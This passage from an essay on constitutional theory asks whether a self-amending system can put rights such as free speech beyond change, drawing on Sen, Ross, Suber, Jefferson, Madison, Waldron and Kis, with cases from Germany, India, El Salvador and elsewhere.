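Property rights are more disputed. A state that owns every home and printing press can silence critics without banning speech, which is a procedural reason to protect some private property. But very rich people can buy newspapers and political influence, so a fair procedure might also require limits on wealth. Ely thought the Constitution protects contracts and property partly to create centres of power outside government, and partly because the framers valued property for its own sake. Neither reason determines how much a legislature may tax or redistribute.

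### Judging an entrenched rule by its content

In the *German Law Journal*, Hohnerlein abandons the attempt to derive every right from a procedure. He instead judges each entrenched rule by whether its content makes ordinary laws more acceptable to the people who must obey them. In his view, simple majority rule deserves respect because it gives citizens equal votes and lets a minority later become the majority. A rule that takes decisions away from simple majorities needs a special justification. Past approval by a larger majority isn't enough, because that majority may have disappeared and the rule may now let a minority block change.

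Hohnerlein accepts entrenching the core of the democratic process and the individual rights that protect people's autonomy, even if those rights don't make democracy run better, because people who lose a vote still need some assurance that the winners will respect them as individuals. He thinks a constitution may put this basic respect for individuals beyond amendment, as Germany does with human dignity, but the detailed rights should remain open to interpretation and amendment. Most rights also allow limits that the state can justify. For example, a city may not ban a demonstration because of a minor traffic delay, but it may have good reasons to move one away from a hospital.

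He applies the same test to property. If the state takes someone's land for a road, it should compensate the owner, who would otherwise pay more for the road than everyone else. Homes and personal belongings need strong protection because people's independence depends on them. Commercial assets need less, and a legislature may regulate them heavily or redistribute very concentrated holdings of land.

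His test excludes many things that constitutions contain, including traditional religious institutions and rules requiring balanced budgets. Citizens reasonably disagree about these, and their supporters can defend them in ordinary politics. The test also excludes many procedures. Under the electoral system that Chile inherited from the Pinochet dictatorship, each constituency had two seats, and a list could win both only if it received twice as many votes as any other. If the left won 60 per cent and the right 35 per cent, each got one seat. Changing the system required a four-sevenths majority in both chambers, which gave the right a veto, and the left did not manage to replace it until 2015.

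The Chilean case is a reason to be wary of locking in procedures because they seem more neutral than values. Hohnerlein would entrench standards of fair elections and leave most details, including the voting system, to ordinary legislation. This would entrench fewer procedures than the republic's founders might want, but more individual rights than Ely's theory provides.

His test doesn't resolve disputes about what individual autonomy requires. Ireland added a right to life of the unborn to its constitution in 1983 and removed it in 2018. Hohnerlein treats the provision mainly as an attempt to entrench Catholic values, but acknowledges that someone could see it as protecting an individual right. Its supporters would say it passed the test, and its opponents would reply that it violated women's autonomy. Someone still has to decide hard cases when rights are sorted by content, and the legal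 philosopher Jeremy Waldron's objection to giving judges that job also applies here.

### Two readers and one book

Even if everyone agreed about which rights to protect, those rights could still conflict with the very modest democratic principle that society should prefer one outcome to another if everyone does. The economist Amartya Sen proved this in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970). People often complain that majority voting is illiberal because a majority could, for instance, forbid you to paint your walls pink, but rights can conflict even with a unanimous preference.

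His theorem concerns social decision functions. Such a function takes each person's ranking of the possible outcomes and produces a social preference, which must leave at least one best option in every set of options that society might face. Sen proved that no social decision function satisfies all three of these conditions:

1. **Unrestricted domain:** the function works for every logically possible combination of individual rankings.
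2. **The Pareto principle:** if everyone prefers *x* to *y*, society prefers *x* to *y*.
3. **Minimal liberalism:** there are at least two people who each have at least one pair of outcomes over which they are decisive. If such a person prefers either outcome in the pair to the other, society does too.

Sen's example has two men and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, the D. H. Lawrence novel that was notorious for its sex scenes. One man is a prude and the other is lewd. There are three possible outcomes:

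- *a*: the prude reads the book
- *b*: the lewd man reads it
- *c*: nobody reads it

The prude would most like nobody to read the book. If someone must, he would rather read it himself than let it corrupt the lewd man, so he ranks the outcomes *c*, *a*, *b*. The lewd man would enjoy reading it, but he would enjoy making the prude read it even more, so he ranks them *a*, *b*, *c*.

Under minimal liberalism, the prude decides whether he reads the book (*a*) or nobody does (*c*). He prefers *c* to *a*, so society must too. The lewd man likewise decides whether he reads it (*b*) or nobody does. He prefers *b* to *c*, so society must too. But both men prefer *a* to *b*, so by the Pareto principle society must prefer *a* to *b*.

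Society now prefers *a* to *b*, *b* to *c*, and *c* to *a*, so whichever outcome it picks, it prefers another. If the two men exercise their rights, they end up at *b*, with the lewd man reading. Both would vote to move to *a*, where the prude reads instead. But the prude would then refuse to read, which leads to *c*, and the lewd man would pick up the book again.

The rights in this example are weaker than minimal liberalism requires, because the prude needs only a right to refuse the book and the lewd man only a right to read it. A set of seminar slides also titled *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (2009) gives the general result for such one-directional rights. The outcome that one person can insist on must differ from the outcome that the other can insist on, and the outcomes they can reject must also differ. In the example, the prude can insist on *c* over *a* and the lewd man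 on *b* over *c*, which is enough for a contradiction.

### Which condition should give way?

Erasmo's *The Impossibility of a Paretian (Il)liberal* traces two main rounds of debate about the theorem, the first in the *Journal of Political Economy* in the early 1970s and the second in *Analyse & Kritik* in the 1990s. The critics have mostly accepted the proof and questioned one of the conditions. Claude Hillinger and Victoria Lapham, for example, objected to Sen's definition of liberalism, and Sen defended it in a reply.

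The philosopher Robert Nozick also rejected Sen's way of describing rights. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he argued that people's rights fix some features of the world, and that any social ranking applies only to what remains. Once the prude refuses to read and the lewd man chooses to, society has nothing left to rank. This avoids the cycle, but both men still prefer a different outcome, so Nozick has to accept that respecting rights can violate the Pareto principle.

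Another option is to let people give up their rights. The prude could agree to read the book if the lewd man promises not to, and both would get the outcome they prefer. This is attractive when people can make and keep such agreements freely. But someone would have to check that the prude really reads the book, and a constitution that makes a right inalienable would not let him trade it away.

Others restrict the domain by assuming that people don't have such meddlesome preferences. The cycle would disappear if each man cared only about his own reading. But people do care about what others read, which is one reason they support censorship. This solution is especially weak for anyone who thinks freedom requires protection from interference, because a person who is free only while the neighbours are tolerant has no such protection.

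Another option is to restrict the Pareto principle. Sen later suggested that some preferences about other people's private lives should not count, even when they are unanimous. A follower of John Stuart Mill might instead apply the principle to the choice of a general code of rights, and let people act as they like within it. The prude and the lewd man could both support a code under which people choose their own books, even though both would prefer to break it in this case.

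This last solution is the closest to the republic's free speech article. Citizens agree on a general rule and accept that they will sometimes dislike its results. This works only if they can't amend the rule whenever they all want a different result in a particular case.

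## Can a system that rewrites its own rules put some of them beyond change?

In the small republic, Article 3 would bar any amendment to the free speech article. But Article 3 is part of the constitution, which 67 members of the assembly and a majority of voters can amend under Article 2. If they can use Article 2 to delete Article 3, the ban protects very little. If they cannot, we need to explain why the founders could make a rule that their successors cannot repeal by the same procedure.

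### Ross's puzzle

The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross argued in 1969 that an amendment rule cannot even amend itself. Suppose the republic wants to replace Article 2 with a rule under which an amendment needs 80 members of the assembly but no referendum. Suber, in *Self-Application*, lays out Ross's reasoning as a deduction. Applied to the republic, it has three steps:

1. An amendment is valid if and only if 67 members and a majority of voters approve it (the old Article 2).
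2. Sixty-seven members and a majority of voters have approved the new Article 2.
3. Therefore the new Article 2 is valid, which means that an amendment is valid if and only if 80 members approve it.

The conclusion contradicts the first premise. An amendment with 70 votes in the assembly and a referendum majority is valid under the old rule and invalid under the new one. A valid deduction from consistent premises can't contradict one of them, so Ross concluded that the new rule can't get its authority from the old one.

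Most people reply that the two rules are never in force at the same time. Ross answered that the new rule still has to derive its authority from the old one, so the old rule has to stand as a premise. Someone could repair the deduction by changing the premise to say that an amendment is valid if it satisfies whatever amendment rule is in force when people adopt it. But that is a further, unwritten rule above Article 2. Ross's own solution was a rule of this sort. Suber (1990), in *The Paradox of Self-Amendment in American Constitutional Law*, points out that nobody can ever lawfully change such a rule, because nothing stands above it and, on Ross's view, it can't amend itself. Ross's solution would therefore imply that every legal system has an unchangeable procedure, whether or not its founders wanted one.

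As Clark explains in *Self-Amendment Paradox*, Ross also thought that a clause is meaningless to the extent that it refers to itself, even if it refers to other things too. If so, Article 3 could not protect itself from repeal. The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that a sentence such as "Nothing in this section shall be amended, including this section" makes perfect sense, because the rest of the section gives it something definite to refer to. Suber thinks Hart is clearly right.

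Hart also distinguished two powers a supreme lawmaker might have. A parliament with continuing power can make any law at any time except one that permanently reduces its own power. A parliament with self-embracing power can make even that law, and is bound by it afterwards. On this view, whether Article 3 can be permanent depends on which power the amenders have. Hart thought the practice of a country's courts and officials determines which one it is.

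Suber finds the distinction useful but doesn't think it removes Ross's contradiction, because permission to adopt an inconsistent rule does not make the rule consistent. He argues that law can function despite the contradiction. By his count, 47 of the 50 US states have amended their own amendment clauses, and no court has struck down such a change for being illogical. He thinks a rule is law if the people and officials of a country accept it as law. By the same test, no rule can be made permanent, because an "unamendable" rule is repealed once a later generation accepts its repeal.

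This account explains convincingly how amendment rules change, but it is a weaker argument against unamendable clauses, because every law, including the law against murder, would lapse if everyone stopped accepting it. As long as judges and officials treat a clause as unamendable, a majority that wants to change it has to persuade or replace them as well as win a vote.

Suber invented a game, Nomic, to illustrate his thesis. Players take turns proposing changes to the rules. According to FOLDOC, an online dictionary of computing, the game starts with 16 "immutable" rules and 13 mutable ones, but players can vote to make an immutable rule mutable and then amend it like any other. Even the rule that players must obey the rules can be changed this way. A German philosopher objected that this rule ought to be fixed. Suber answers in *Paradox of Self-Amendment* that he included it so that players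 could amend it, and that if they do, "they deserve what they get". Nomic shows that a group can make decisions without any permanently fixed rule, and that requiring two votes instead of one slows change. But players who ruin a game can start another one, and starting over is harder for citizens who have abolished their elections.

### Repeal the protection, then the right

The two-vote method in Nomic can also get around a carelessly drafted constitution. Article 3 of the republic does not forbid its own repeal, so citizens could repeal it first and then repeal Article 1. *A Fossilised Constitution?* (2004) discusses this as the "theory of the double amendment", which the Brazilian jurist Ferreira Filho explicitly defended. The US Constitution has the same gap. Its amendment article forbids depriving a state of its equal vote in the Senate without its consent, but does not expressly forbid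 removing that protection.

New Mexico's 1911 constitution restricted changes to its own amendment procedure. Section 1 of the amendment article described the ordinary way of amending, and Section 5 allowed changes to Section 1 only through a special convention. In 1970 the state's attorney general advised that an ordinary amendment could repeal Section 5. Suber reports in *Entrenchment, Self-Entrenchment, and Disentrenchment of the Amendment Clause Itself* that attempts to do so in 1965, 1970 and 1971 all failed. But Section 1 had arguably already been changed without a convention. In 1964 an amendment to a different article restricted what the legislature could consider in even-numbered years, and an earlier attorney general concluded that this also restricted when it could propose amendments.

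Double entrenchment prevents the two-step escape by also protecting the clause that does the protecting. In the republic, Article 3 would bar amendments to both Article 1 and Article 3. New South Wales used double entrenchment in a 1929 law that required a referendum to abolish the upper house and a referendum to repeal that requirement. After an election, a new majority in parliament passed bills to do both without asking the voters. The High Court of Australia ruled against the new majority in 1931, and the Privy Council in London agreed in 1932. A government finally held a referendum on abolition in 1961, and voters chose to keep the upper house.

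Even under double entrenchment, amenders can change who votes on amendments. South Africa's 1909 constitution required a two-thirds vote of both houses, sitting together, to remove voters in the Cape from the common roll because of their race, and it protected that requirement in the same way. In 1952 the highest court struck down an attempt to get around the requirement. The government then enlarged the Senate from 48 members to 89, filled the new seats with its supporters, and got its two-thirds majority in 1956. Founders who want double entrenchment to work therefore also need to protect the rules about who sits in the amending body.

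### Rules that would survive their own use

Legal protection for a rule matters less if too few voters want to replace it. The economists Barbera and Jackson (2000), in *Choosing How to Choose*, call a voting rule self-stable if a society using it would not vote to replace it with any other. If the rule requires *s* votes to pass a change, this means that fewer than *s* voters prefer any given alternative.

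Voters in the model choose a rule before they know which changes they will later support. Each knows only how likely they are to support a change, and wants to end up on the winning side. In one example with ten voters, six are reformers, each with a 99 per cent chance of supporting any given change, and four are cautious, each with a 1 per cent chance.

A reformer would want a change to require four votes. If exactly four people support a change, they are almost certainly all reformers, so she has about a four in six chance of being one of them. If only three support it, her chance is just below half, and she would rather the change failed. By the same reasoning, a cautious voter would want a change to require eight votes, because when eight people support it, about half of the cautious voters are probably among them. The table applies this test to every possible rule.

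| Votes needed for a change | Who would replace the rule? | Self-stable? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | All ten voters would raise it | No |
| 4 | The four cautious voters would raise it | No |
| 5 or 6 | The six reformers would lower it to 4 | No |
| 7 or 8 | Nobody has enough votes | Yes |
| 9 or 10 | All ten voters would lower it | No |

Neither simple majority rule, which needs six votes here, nor the least demanding rule that the reformers want would survive a vote on itself. If a change needs only four votes, the four cautious voters can raise the requirement to eight, and the six reformers then lack the votes to lower it. A minority could therefore use an easily changed procedure to lock in the one it prefers.

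Some societies have no self-stable rule, such as Barbera and Jackson's example of five voters who would replace every possible rule with another. Their remedy is to use one rule for ordinary decisions and a stricter one for changing rules. Majority rule for ordinary decisions, combined with unanimity for changing that rule, is always self-stable. Among the ten voters, requiring seven votes to change the rule is enough to protect majority rule, because only six people want to lower the threshold for ordinary decisions. But the seven-vote requirement must also apply to changes to itself, as it effectively does in their model. Otherwise the six reformers could first reduce it to six votes and then lower the ordinary threshold.

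In California, school bonds needed two-thirds of the votes in a local election, but a simple majority in a state referendum could change that requirement. In 2000, Proposition 39 lowered it to 55 per cent. The proposition itself won 53.4 per cent, which would not have been enough to pass a school bond under either the old rule or the new one.

Self-stability depends on what people currently want. If one of the four cautious voters became a reformer, the seven reformers could lower the ordinary rule to four votes, even under the stricter requirement. The model also covers only the number of votes needed, so it can't show whether a ban on censorship would last. It does suggest that founders should check who would gain by changing each procedure before relying on it to protect anything else.

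### What Germany made unamendable

Germany's Basic Law of 1949 contains the best-known unamendable clause. Article 79(3) bars amendments that affect the division of the country into federal states, the states' participation in legislation, or the principles laid down in Articles 1 and 20. Article 1 makes human dignity inviolable, acknowledges human rights, and makes the basic rights that follow binding on parliament, government and courts. Article 20 establishes democracy, the welfare state, federalism and the rule of law. Article 79(3) does not name the articles in between, which list the other basic rights, including freedom of expression in Article 5.

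Two-thirds of each house of Germany's parliament can amend the free expression clause, but they probably can't abolish free expression. The Federal Constitutional Court held in its *Lüth* judgment of 1958 that a free democracy depends on free expression, so an amendment that silenced the opposition would affect the principles of Article 20. Punishing people for their private beliefs would violate their dignity under Article 1.

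The Court decides how much more than this the clause protects, and it has read the clause narrowly. In 1970, by five votes to three, it upheld an amendment that let the state tap telephones without telling the people affected, and let a body appointed by parliament review the taps instead of the courts. In 2004 it upheld another that allowed microphones in suspects' homes, though it held that dignity protects a core of private life from any surveillance. On this approach, parliament could probably amend Article 5 to restrict advertising or insults to religion, but not criticism of the government.

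Article 79(3) does not list itself among the things it protects, so its text allows the two-step escape. Most German constitutional lawyers nevertheless interpret the article as doubly entrenched. They think repealing it would be invalid, because a ban that amenders could simply remove would be pointless.

### India's unwritten limits

India's constitution has no unamendable clause, but its Supreme Court has limited parliament's power to amend it. In *Kesavananda Bharati v. State of Kerala* (1973), the Court ruled seven to six that parliament may amend any article, including those on fundamental rights, but may not alter the constitution's basic structure. The majority reasoned that amending a constitution means changing it while keeping its identity, so the power to amend it does not include the power to destroy it. The judges did not agree on a full list of what the basic structure contains,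 but the Court has since held that it includes democracy, judicial review, secularism and federalism.

Parliament responded in 1976, during a state of emergency in which the government had jailed many opponents. It added clauses to the amendment rule declaring that its power to amend had no limit and that no court could question an amendment. In *Minerva Mills v. Union of India* (1980), the Court struck down both clauses. It held that parliament's limited power to amend was itself part of the basic structure, so parliament could not use that power to make it unlimited. This is Ross's puzzle in practice, and the Court solved it by holding that the limit also protected itself from amendment. In the same case, by four votes to one, the Court struck down an amendment that let a wide range of laws override the rights to equality and free speech, among others.

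The basic structure doctrine covers attacks that founders did not foresee, because nobody has to list the protected articles in advance. But it also lets judges decide which amendments go too far. In 2015 India's Supreme Court used it, by four votes to one, to strike down an amendment that Parliament had passed with almost no opposition. The amendment gave politicians and outside experts a role in appointing judges. The judges considered judicial independence part of the basic structure, and critics pointed out that they were also protecting their own control over appointments.

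### El Salvador changes the amendment rule

Under El Salvador's 1983 constitution, one legislative assembly had to approve an amendment by a simple majority, and the next had to ratify it by two-thirds. The constitution also barred any amendment to the articles on alternation in the presidency, which stopped presidents from staying in office.

In April 2024, two days before its successor took office, the outgoing assembly approved a change to this procedure. The new assembly ratified it on 29 January 2025 by 57 votes to 3. Two assemblies had approved the change, as the rule required, but voters had no chance to express a view between the two votes because they had elected the new assembly in February 2024. Under the new procedure, three-quarters of a single assembly can both approve and ratify an amendment.

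The assembly used this power on 31 July 2025. By the same 57 votes to 3, it allowed unlimited presidential re-election, lengthened the term from five years to six, abolished the run-off, and moved the next presidential election from 2029 to 2027. The three-quarters threshold is higher than two-thirds, but it made no difference because President Nayib Bukele's party and its allies held 95 per cent of the seats. Removing the old delay in January did make a difference, because the July amendments would otherwise have had to wait for another assembly.

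The ban on amending the articles about alternation should still have been an obstacle, but no independent court was left to enforce it. In 2021 the assembly had replaced the judges of the constitutional chamber, and the new judges soon ruled that a president could serve two terms in a row. (Judges in Honduras also allowed re-election, in 2015, by setting aside an unamendable ban on it.) In El Salvador the clause failed because one party controlled both the body that could amend the constitution and the court that could block amendments.

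### The people above the amenders

Many lawyers use the idea of constituent power, which Emmanuel-Joseph Sieyès set out in 1789, to explain why those who amend a constitution have less power than those who made it. Sieyès argued that the people make the constitution and that every institution under it has only the powers they delegate. On this view, a legislature with the delegated power to amend the constitution may not destroy it, though the people may, just as a builder hired to repair a house may not demolish it without the owners' consent.

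On this theory, unamendable clauses bind the amending power but not the constituent power. The Basic Law provides for both powers. Under its final article, Article 146, it lapses when a constitution freely adopted by the German people takes effect. In its 2009 judgment on the European Union's Lisbon Treaty, the Constitutional Court held that parliament has no authority to give up the constitution's identity, for example by joining a European federal state, and that only the people could decide to do so. The court left open whether dignity, freedom and equality would limit even the people.

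A system can revise itself and have unamendable rights without contradiction. The amendment procedure cannot change those rights, but the people can still adopt a new constitution. Article 3 of the republic would therefore not put free speech beyond all change, because a new constitution could omit it.

It is hard to tell when the people are exercising their constituent power, because that power has no procedure of its own. If it had one, it would be another delegated power. Venezuela's 1961 constitution had no provision for a constituent assembly, but in January 1999 the Supreme Court allowed President Hugo Chávez to hold a referendum on electing one. His supporters won more than 90 per cent of the seats. The assembly took powers from the sitting congress and judges before voters approved its new constitution in December. Supporters called this popular sovereignty, while opponents called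 it a way for the president to escape the old constitution's limits. A theory that lets the people do anything needs a test for who speaks for them, and an election is a poor test when the president's side has designed its rules.

### Rights that states cannot repeal alone

International law has some rules that states may not contract out of. Under Article 53 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a treaty is void if it conflicts with a peremptory norm, a rule that the international community of states as a whole accepts as allowing no exceptions. So two governments cannot make torture lawful between them by signing a treaty. But under the same article, a later norm of the same rank can modify a peremptory norm, so even these rules are not permanent.

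The Convention gives no procedure for replacing a peremptory norm. States can't replace one by an ordinary treaty, because the treaty would be void. Almost all states would have to accept that the old rule no longer binds and that the new one allows no exceptions. The first states to act on the new rule would be breaking the law. This comes close to Suber's view that acceptance can validate what the existing rules forbid. Change is therefore extremely difficult, but not ruled out.

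Free speech does not clearly have this rank. In 2022 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, published a list of examples that it said was not complete. The list included the bans on torture, slavery, genocide, apartheid and aggression, but not the right to freedom of expression. For most countries, that right depends on treaties such as the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights.

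A state might try to leave the treaty instead of amending it. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Covenant in August 1997. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, replied in a general comment that international law does not allow states to withdraw. The Covenant has no withdrawal clause, and the Committee thought the drafters had left one out on purpose, because they included one in the optional protocol that lets individuals bring complaints. It also argued that the rights belong to the people living in a country, who keep them when the government changes or the state breaks up.

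The Committee's general comments are not binding judgments, but the UN Secretary-General, who holds the treaty, took a similar position, allowing withdrawal only if every other party agreed. Other human rights treaties are easier to leave. The European Convention on Human Rights lets a state withdraw on six months' notice once it has been a party for five years. The Covenant's optional protocol also allows withdrawal. Jamaica left it in 1997, so people there could no longer complain to the Committee, though they kept their Covenant rights on paper. North Korea remained a party to the Covenant and later sent the Committee another report, but its government still punishes people for criticising it.

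## By what right does one generation bind the majorities of the next?

Suppose a large majority of the small republic's founders adopt Article 3, which bars any amendment to the free speech article. A century later the founders are all dead, and most citizens want to change the free speech article. They can object that Article 3 binds them even though they never agreed to it, and that the people who did agree don't have to live with the results. Lawyers call this the dead-hand objection.

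### A term of nineteen years

The best-known form of the objection is in *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison* (1789). Jefferson, then the American minister in revolutionary Paris, asked whether one generation has a right to bind another. He started from the principle that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living". Someone with a usufruct may use a field and keep its crops, but may not ruin it or give it away for good. When a landowner dies, the law decides who inherits the land and whether the heir must pay the owner's debts. But no society stands above two successive generations to make such a law for them, so Jefferson thought they were related like two independent nations.

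To work out how long a generation may bind itself, Jefferson first imagined that everyone was born on the same day, turned 21 together and died together 34 years later. At 21 they could take on debts for 34 years, and at 54 for only one. Real populations change daily, so he then calculated how long it takes for half of the adults alive on a given date to die. He used a table by the French naturalist Buffon of the ages at death of 23,994 people. A country with that many births a year and the same pattern of deaths would always have 617,703 people, 348,417 of them over 21. Half of those adults would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which Jefferson rounded to 19 years. Since the number of adults stays the same, half of the adults at that point would be people who were too young to take part in the original decision.

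Jefferson concluded that no nation can validly take on a debt for longer than 19 years. If Louis XV's generation had borrowed from Genoa, spent the money on pleasure and left all the payments to begin 19 years later, the next generation would owe nothing. He thought constitutions and ordinary laws also expire after 19 years, and that enforcing them for longer is "an act of force, and not of right". The term depends on how long people live, and in a rich country today it might be about 35 years.

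He expected the reply that the living can always repeal a law they dislike. He wrote that this would be enough if a majority could always get its way fairly and without obstacles, but that unequal representation, factions and bribery get in the way under every form of government. Because of inertia, a law that lasts until someone repeals it is more likely to survive than one that lapses unless someone renews it.

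Jefferson did not think basic rights expire. In the same letter he wrote that the living get their rights over the soil from nature, not from their predecessors, and in 1824 he told the English reformer John Cartwright that nothing is unchangeable except the inherent and unalienable rights of man. The French National Convention's *Declaration of the Rights of Man and Citizen* (1793) combined the same two ideas. Under Article 28, a people always has the right to change its constitution, and "one generation cannot subject to its law the future generations." But Article 7 bars any ban on a free press, peaceful assembly or the free pursuit of religion. Voters ratified the constitution that contained these articles, but the Convention suspended it because of the war, and France adopted a different one in 1795.

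If rights come from nature, a later majority that abolishes free speech does wrong, whatever the founders wrote. This view answers the dead-hand objection only for people who agree about what nature requires. The living still have to decide which rights are natural and what those rights cover. A constitution that settles this for them again imposes the founders' opinion.

### Madison's three replies

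Madison, then a leading member of the first US Congress, called the idea a great one in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson* (1790) but doubted that it could work. He worried that if a government needs a fresh decision to continue past a fixed date, the country might reach that date without one, leaving a gap in authority. A government revised so often would also lose the respect that comes with age, and the revisions might create new factions.

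Ordinary laws raised a similar problem. Most property rights depend on them, so if the laws lapsed, people who wanted the old rights back would fight those who wanted new ones. Property would lose value as the expiry date approached, and people would have less reason to work hard. Expiry could be just as dangerous for free speech. If the republic's free speech article lapsed every 19 years, a government that wanted to jail its critics would only need to block the renewal.

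Madison's second reply was that the living owe a debt to the dead for the improvements they inherit. The living may have a natural claim to the earth in its natural state, but not to the roads and harbours that earlier people built. A generation may also borrow to repel an invader, and its descendants benefit from not having been conquered. Madison thought obligations could be passed down as long as the burdens were no greater than the benefits. A free speech clause meets this standard well, since later generations inherit a free press and a habit of open debate along with the restriction. But they can be grateful for these benefits without having to keep the clause unchanged.

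His third reply was that people tacitly consent to established laws by not objecting to them. He argued that Jefferson needed tacit consent too, because majority rule is not a law of nature. People agree to it because it is convenient, and strictly speaking the first agreement had to be unanimous. If silence never counted as consent, each person who came of age would be free of the majority's laws until they expressly accepted them.

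This is a good argument against automatic expiry, but it gives little support to a rule that blocks repeal. Madison infers consent only where "no positive dissent appears". Once 66 of the republic's 100 assembly members have voted to change a rule, dissent has appeared, and their earlier silence can't justify holding them to it.

### What 34 votes can do

Suppose an assembly of 100 members can repeal a right only by a two-thirds majority, and everyone votes. Each vote to keep the right then counts for as much as two votes to repeal it. Repeal needs 67 votes, so 34 members can stop the other 66. If 66 members favor repeal in every generation for 500 years, the right still stands at the end.

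An earlier generation wrote the supermajority rule, but it blocks a change only when a minority of living members votes against that change. The objection that the dead bind the living fits an unamendable clause better, because such a clause holds even if all 100 living members vote against it.

In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved a theorem that shows what is special about simple majority rule. It applies to a choice between two options, where each person can vote for either option or abstain and the result can be a win or a tie. Majority rule is the only voting rule that meets all four of these conditions:

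1. It gives a result for every possible combination of votes.
2. It is anonymous, so the result stays the same if two voters swap their votes.
3. It is neutral between the options, so if everyone who voted for one option had voted for the other, and the reverse, the result would also be reversed.
4. It is positively responsive. If an option is winning or tied, and one voter moves towards it while nobody else changes, that option wins.

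A two-thirds rule for repeal breaks the third condition, as the table shows.

| Votes to repeal | Votes to keep | Result by simple majority | Result if repeal needs two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60 | Keep | Keep |
| 60 | 40 | Repeal | Keep |
| 66 | 34 | Repeal | Keep |
| 67 | 33 | Repeal | Repeal |

Sixty votes out of 100 are enough to keep the right but not to repeal it. Calling every result a tie unless one side reaches two-thirds would restore neutrality, but it would violate the fourth condition, because at 60 to 40 one more vote for repeal would not break the tie. In practice the outcome would be the same, since the right stays in force during a tie.

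May's theorem leaves open whether every rule should be neutral. A club might expel someone only if two-thirds of its members agree, because expelling a good member is worse than keeping a bad one. Founders can make the same argument about free speech, that losing it by mistake is worse than keeping too much of it. But that argument depends on the importance of free speech, since a two-thirds rule protects bad laws just as well.

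### Ulysses and his crew

One common defence treats a constitution as a promise that a people makes to itself. In Homer's story, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song makes sailors swim to their deaths. He orders his crew to tie him to the mast and to ignore him if he begs for release. In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the social theorist Jon Elster used the story to explain precommitment. Ulysses briefly loses some freedom but gets what he wanted when he was thinking clearly. A calm people might similarly entrench free speech because it expects to want censorship during some future panic.

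Elster later doubted that the Ulysses story fits whole societies. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) he pointed out that constitution-makers often bind other people, such as their political rivals or descendants, rather than themselves. Ulysses also had ropes and a crew he could not overpower, whereas a society has nothing outside itself to hold it to its promise. And people often write constitutions during a crisis, so the founders themselves may not be thinking calmly.

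The first of these doubts is the most serious for a rule that lasts for centuries. A woman who hands over her car keys before drinking restrains herself. After a century, none of the founders is among the people their rule restrains. The two groups share a country and perhaps some ideals, but proponents of the dead-hand objection dispute that this makes them one self.

### Rules that let a majority act

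In *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, the political theorist Stephen Holmes (1988) asked why a framework from two centuries ago should have so much power over the living. He tried to show that constitutional limits can help the people who live under them even if everyone is rational. In the philosopher János Kis's summary, Holmes answers that people cannot decide anything as a group until they have a common procedure for deciding. If they could reopen that procedure during every dispute, they would never get to the dispute itself. By making the procedure hard to change, founders enable later generations to act together.

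This explains why a society needs some settled procedure, but it supports much less entrenchment than most constitutions contain, and New Zealand manages with almost none. Holmes's point also applies better to rules about how to vote than to limits on what people may vote for. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron drew this distinction in his reply. A group that adopts a procedure accepts whatever it produces, while Ulysses had himself tied up to prevent one particular act. A ban on censorship is more like Ulysses' ropes than like a voting rule, unless free speech is itself part of a fair vote.

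### Waldron on disagreement

Waldron's main objection to precommitment is that people disagree about rights in good faith. Citizens who want to ban racist speech may have thought about the question as carefully as the founders did and reached a different answer, whereas a drunk who demands his car keys is not offering a considered view about road safety. If so, all that changes from one generation to the next is how many people hold each view, and nobody has shown that the earlier majority had better judgment.

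In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), Waldron gives the example of a woman who decides to believe in God after years of doubt. She locks up her books on theology and gives a friend the key, telling him never to return it. Later she has new doubts and asks for it back. If the friend refuses, he is taking one side of an argument she is still having with herself, and it's hard to see how this protects her autonomy.

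He also objects that judges are unlike the crew. The sailors only had to carry out Ulysses's precise order, but judges have to use their own judgment to apply a constitution's abstract phrases. A legislature could deal with panics by making itself wait before it passes certain laws, and then decide by simple majority.

This last suggestion would help against a short panic but not against a prejudice that lasts for decades. Waldron thinks it is insulting to design institutions on the assumption that majorities will prey on minorities. But a right can also protect someone from well-meaning voters, who may know very little about the people their laws affect.

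### Kis's reply

Kis, in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited* (2009), accepts that citizens disagree in good faith, and even assumes that both citizens and politicians care about justice. He then argues that if Waldron's objections make judicial review undemocratic, they should make elected legislatures, which Waldron defends, undemocratic too. Like judges, members of an elected assembly are a small minority of the people and follow their own judgment instead of precise instructions.

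Kis replaces the contrast between a calm self and a confused one with a contrast between better and worse procedures. He starts from the jury theorem of the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. If each of 101 people independently has a 55 per cent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, the majority will be right about 84 per cent of the time. With 1,001 people it will be right more than 99 per cent of the time. A larger electorate is therefore more reliable if its voters remain as accurate, but each of them has less chance of affecting the result and so less reason to study the question. If average accuracy falls just below 50 per cent, the majority of a very large electorate is almost certain to be wrong. Kis thinks representatives do better because studying public questions is their job and their votes are more likely to affect the result.

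Elections, however, give representatives a reason to defer to voters they know are mistaken. Suppose a party's members believe that a small religious group is harmless, but voters in a few close districts want to ban its schools. The party may vote for the ban because it honestly expects its rivals to do more harm if they win. Judges do not face this pressure, and a single member of the group can bring a case and demand an answer. Kis therefore thinks that people who sincerely want to treat one another as equals have a reason to let courts review laws that affect basic rights.

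Kis requires that the people keep control of both the legislature and the courts. Voters control representatives by removing them. The legislature controls judges by passing a revised version of a law they have struck down, or by amending the constitution. Amendment should be quite difficult, but it must be possible for a broad and lasting coalition. Kis's argument thus supports a supermajority rule but not an unamendable clause, which would deprive citizens of their final means of control.

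Kis's reply defends courts better than it defends founders. If judicial review protects equality better than the alternatives, the living have a reason to keep it until they find something better, whether or not their ancestors chose it. Kis also doesn't explain why today's judges should apply a list of rights written two centuries ago rather than one the living have recently approved.

### Does a founding vote make a right democratic?

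Another version of the argument relies on how people adopted the right. The American legal scholar Bruce Ackerman distinguishes ordinary politics, when most people pay little attention and politicians trade favours, from rare periods when a whole people debates its constitution. On this view, a court that enforces a right adopted in one of those periods protects the people's considered will against a passing majority.

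Waldron replied that a vote can't make a measure democratic. After long and careful debate, a people might vote to be ruled by a dictator. There might be a reason to respect the vote, but "it would not follow that dictatorship is democratic".

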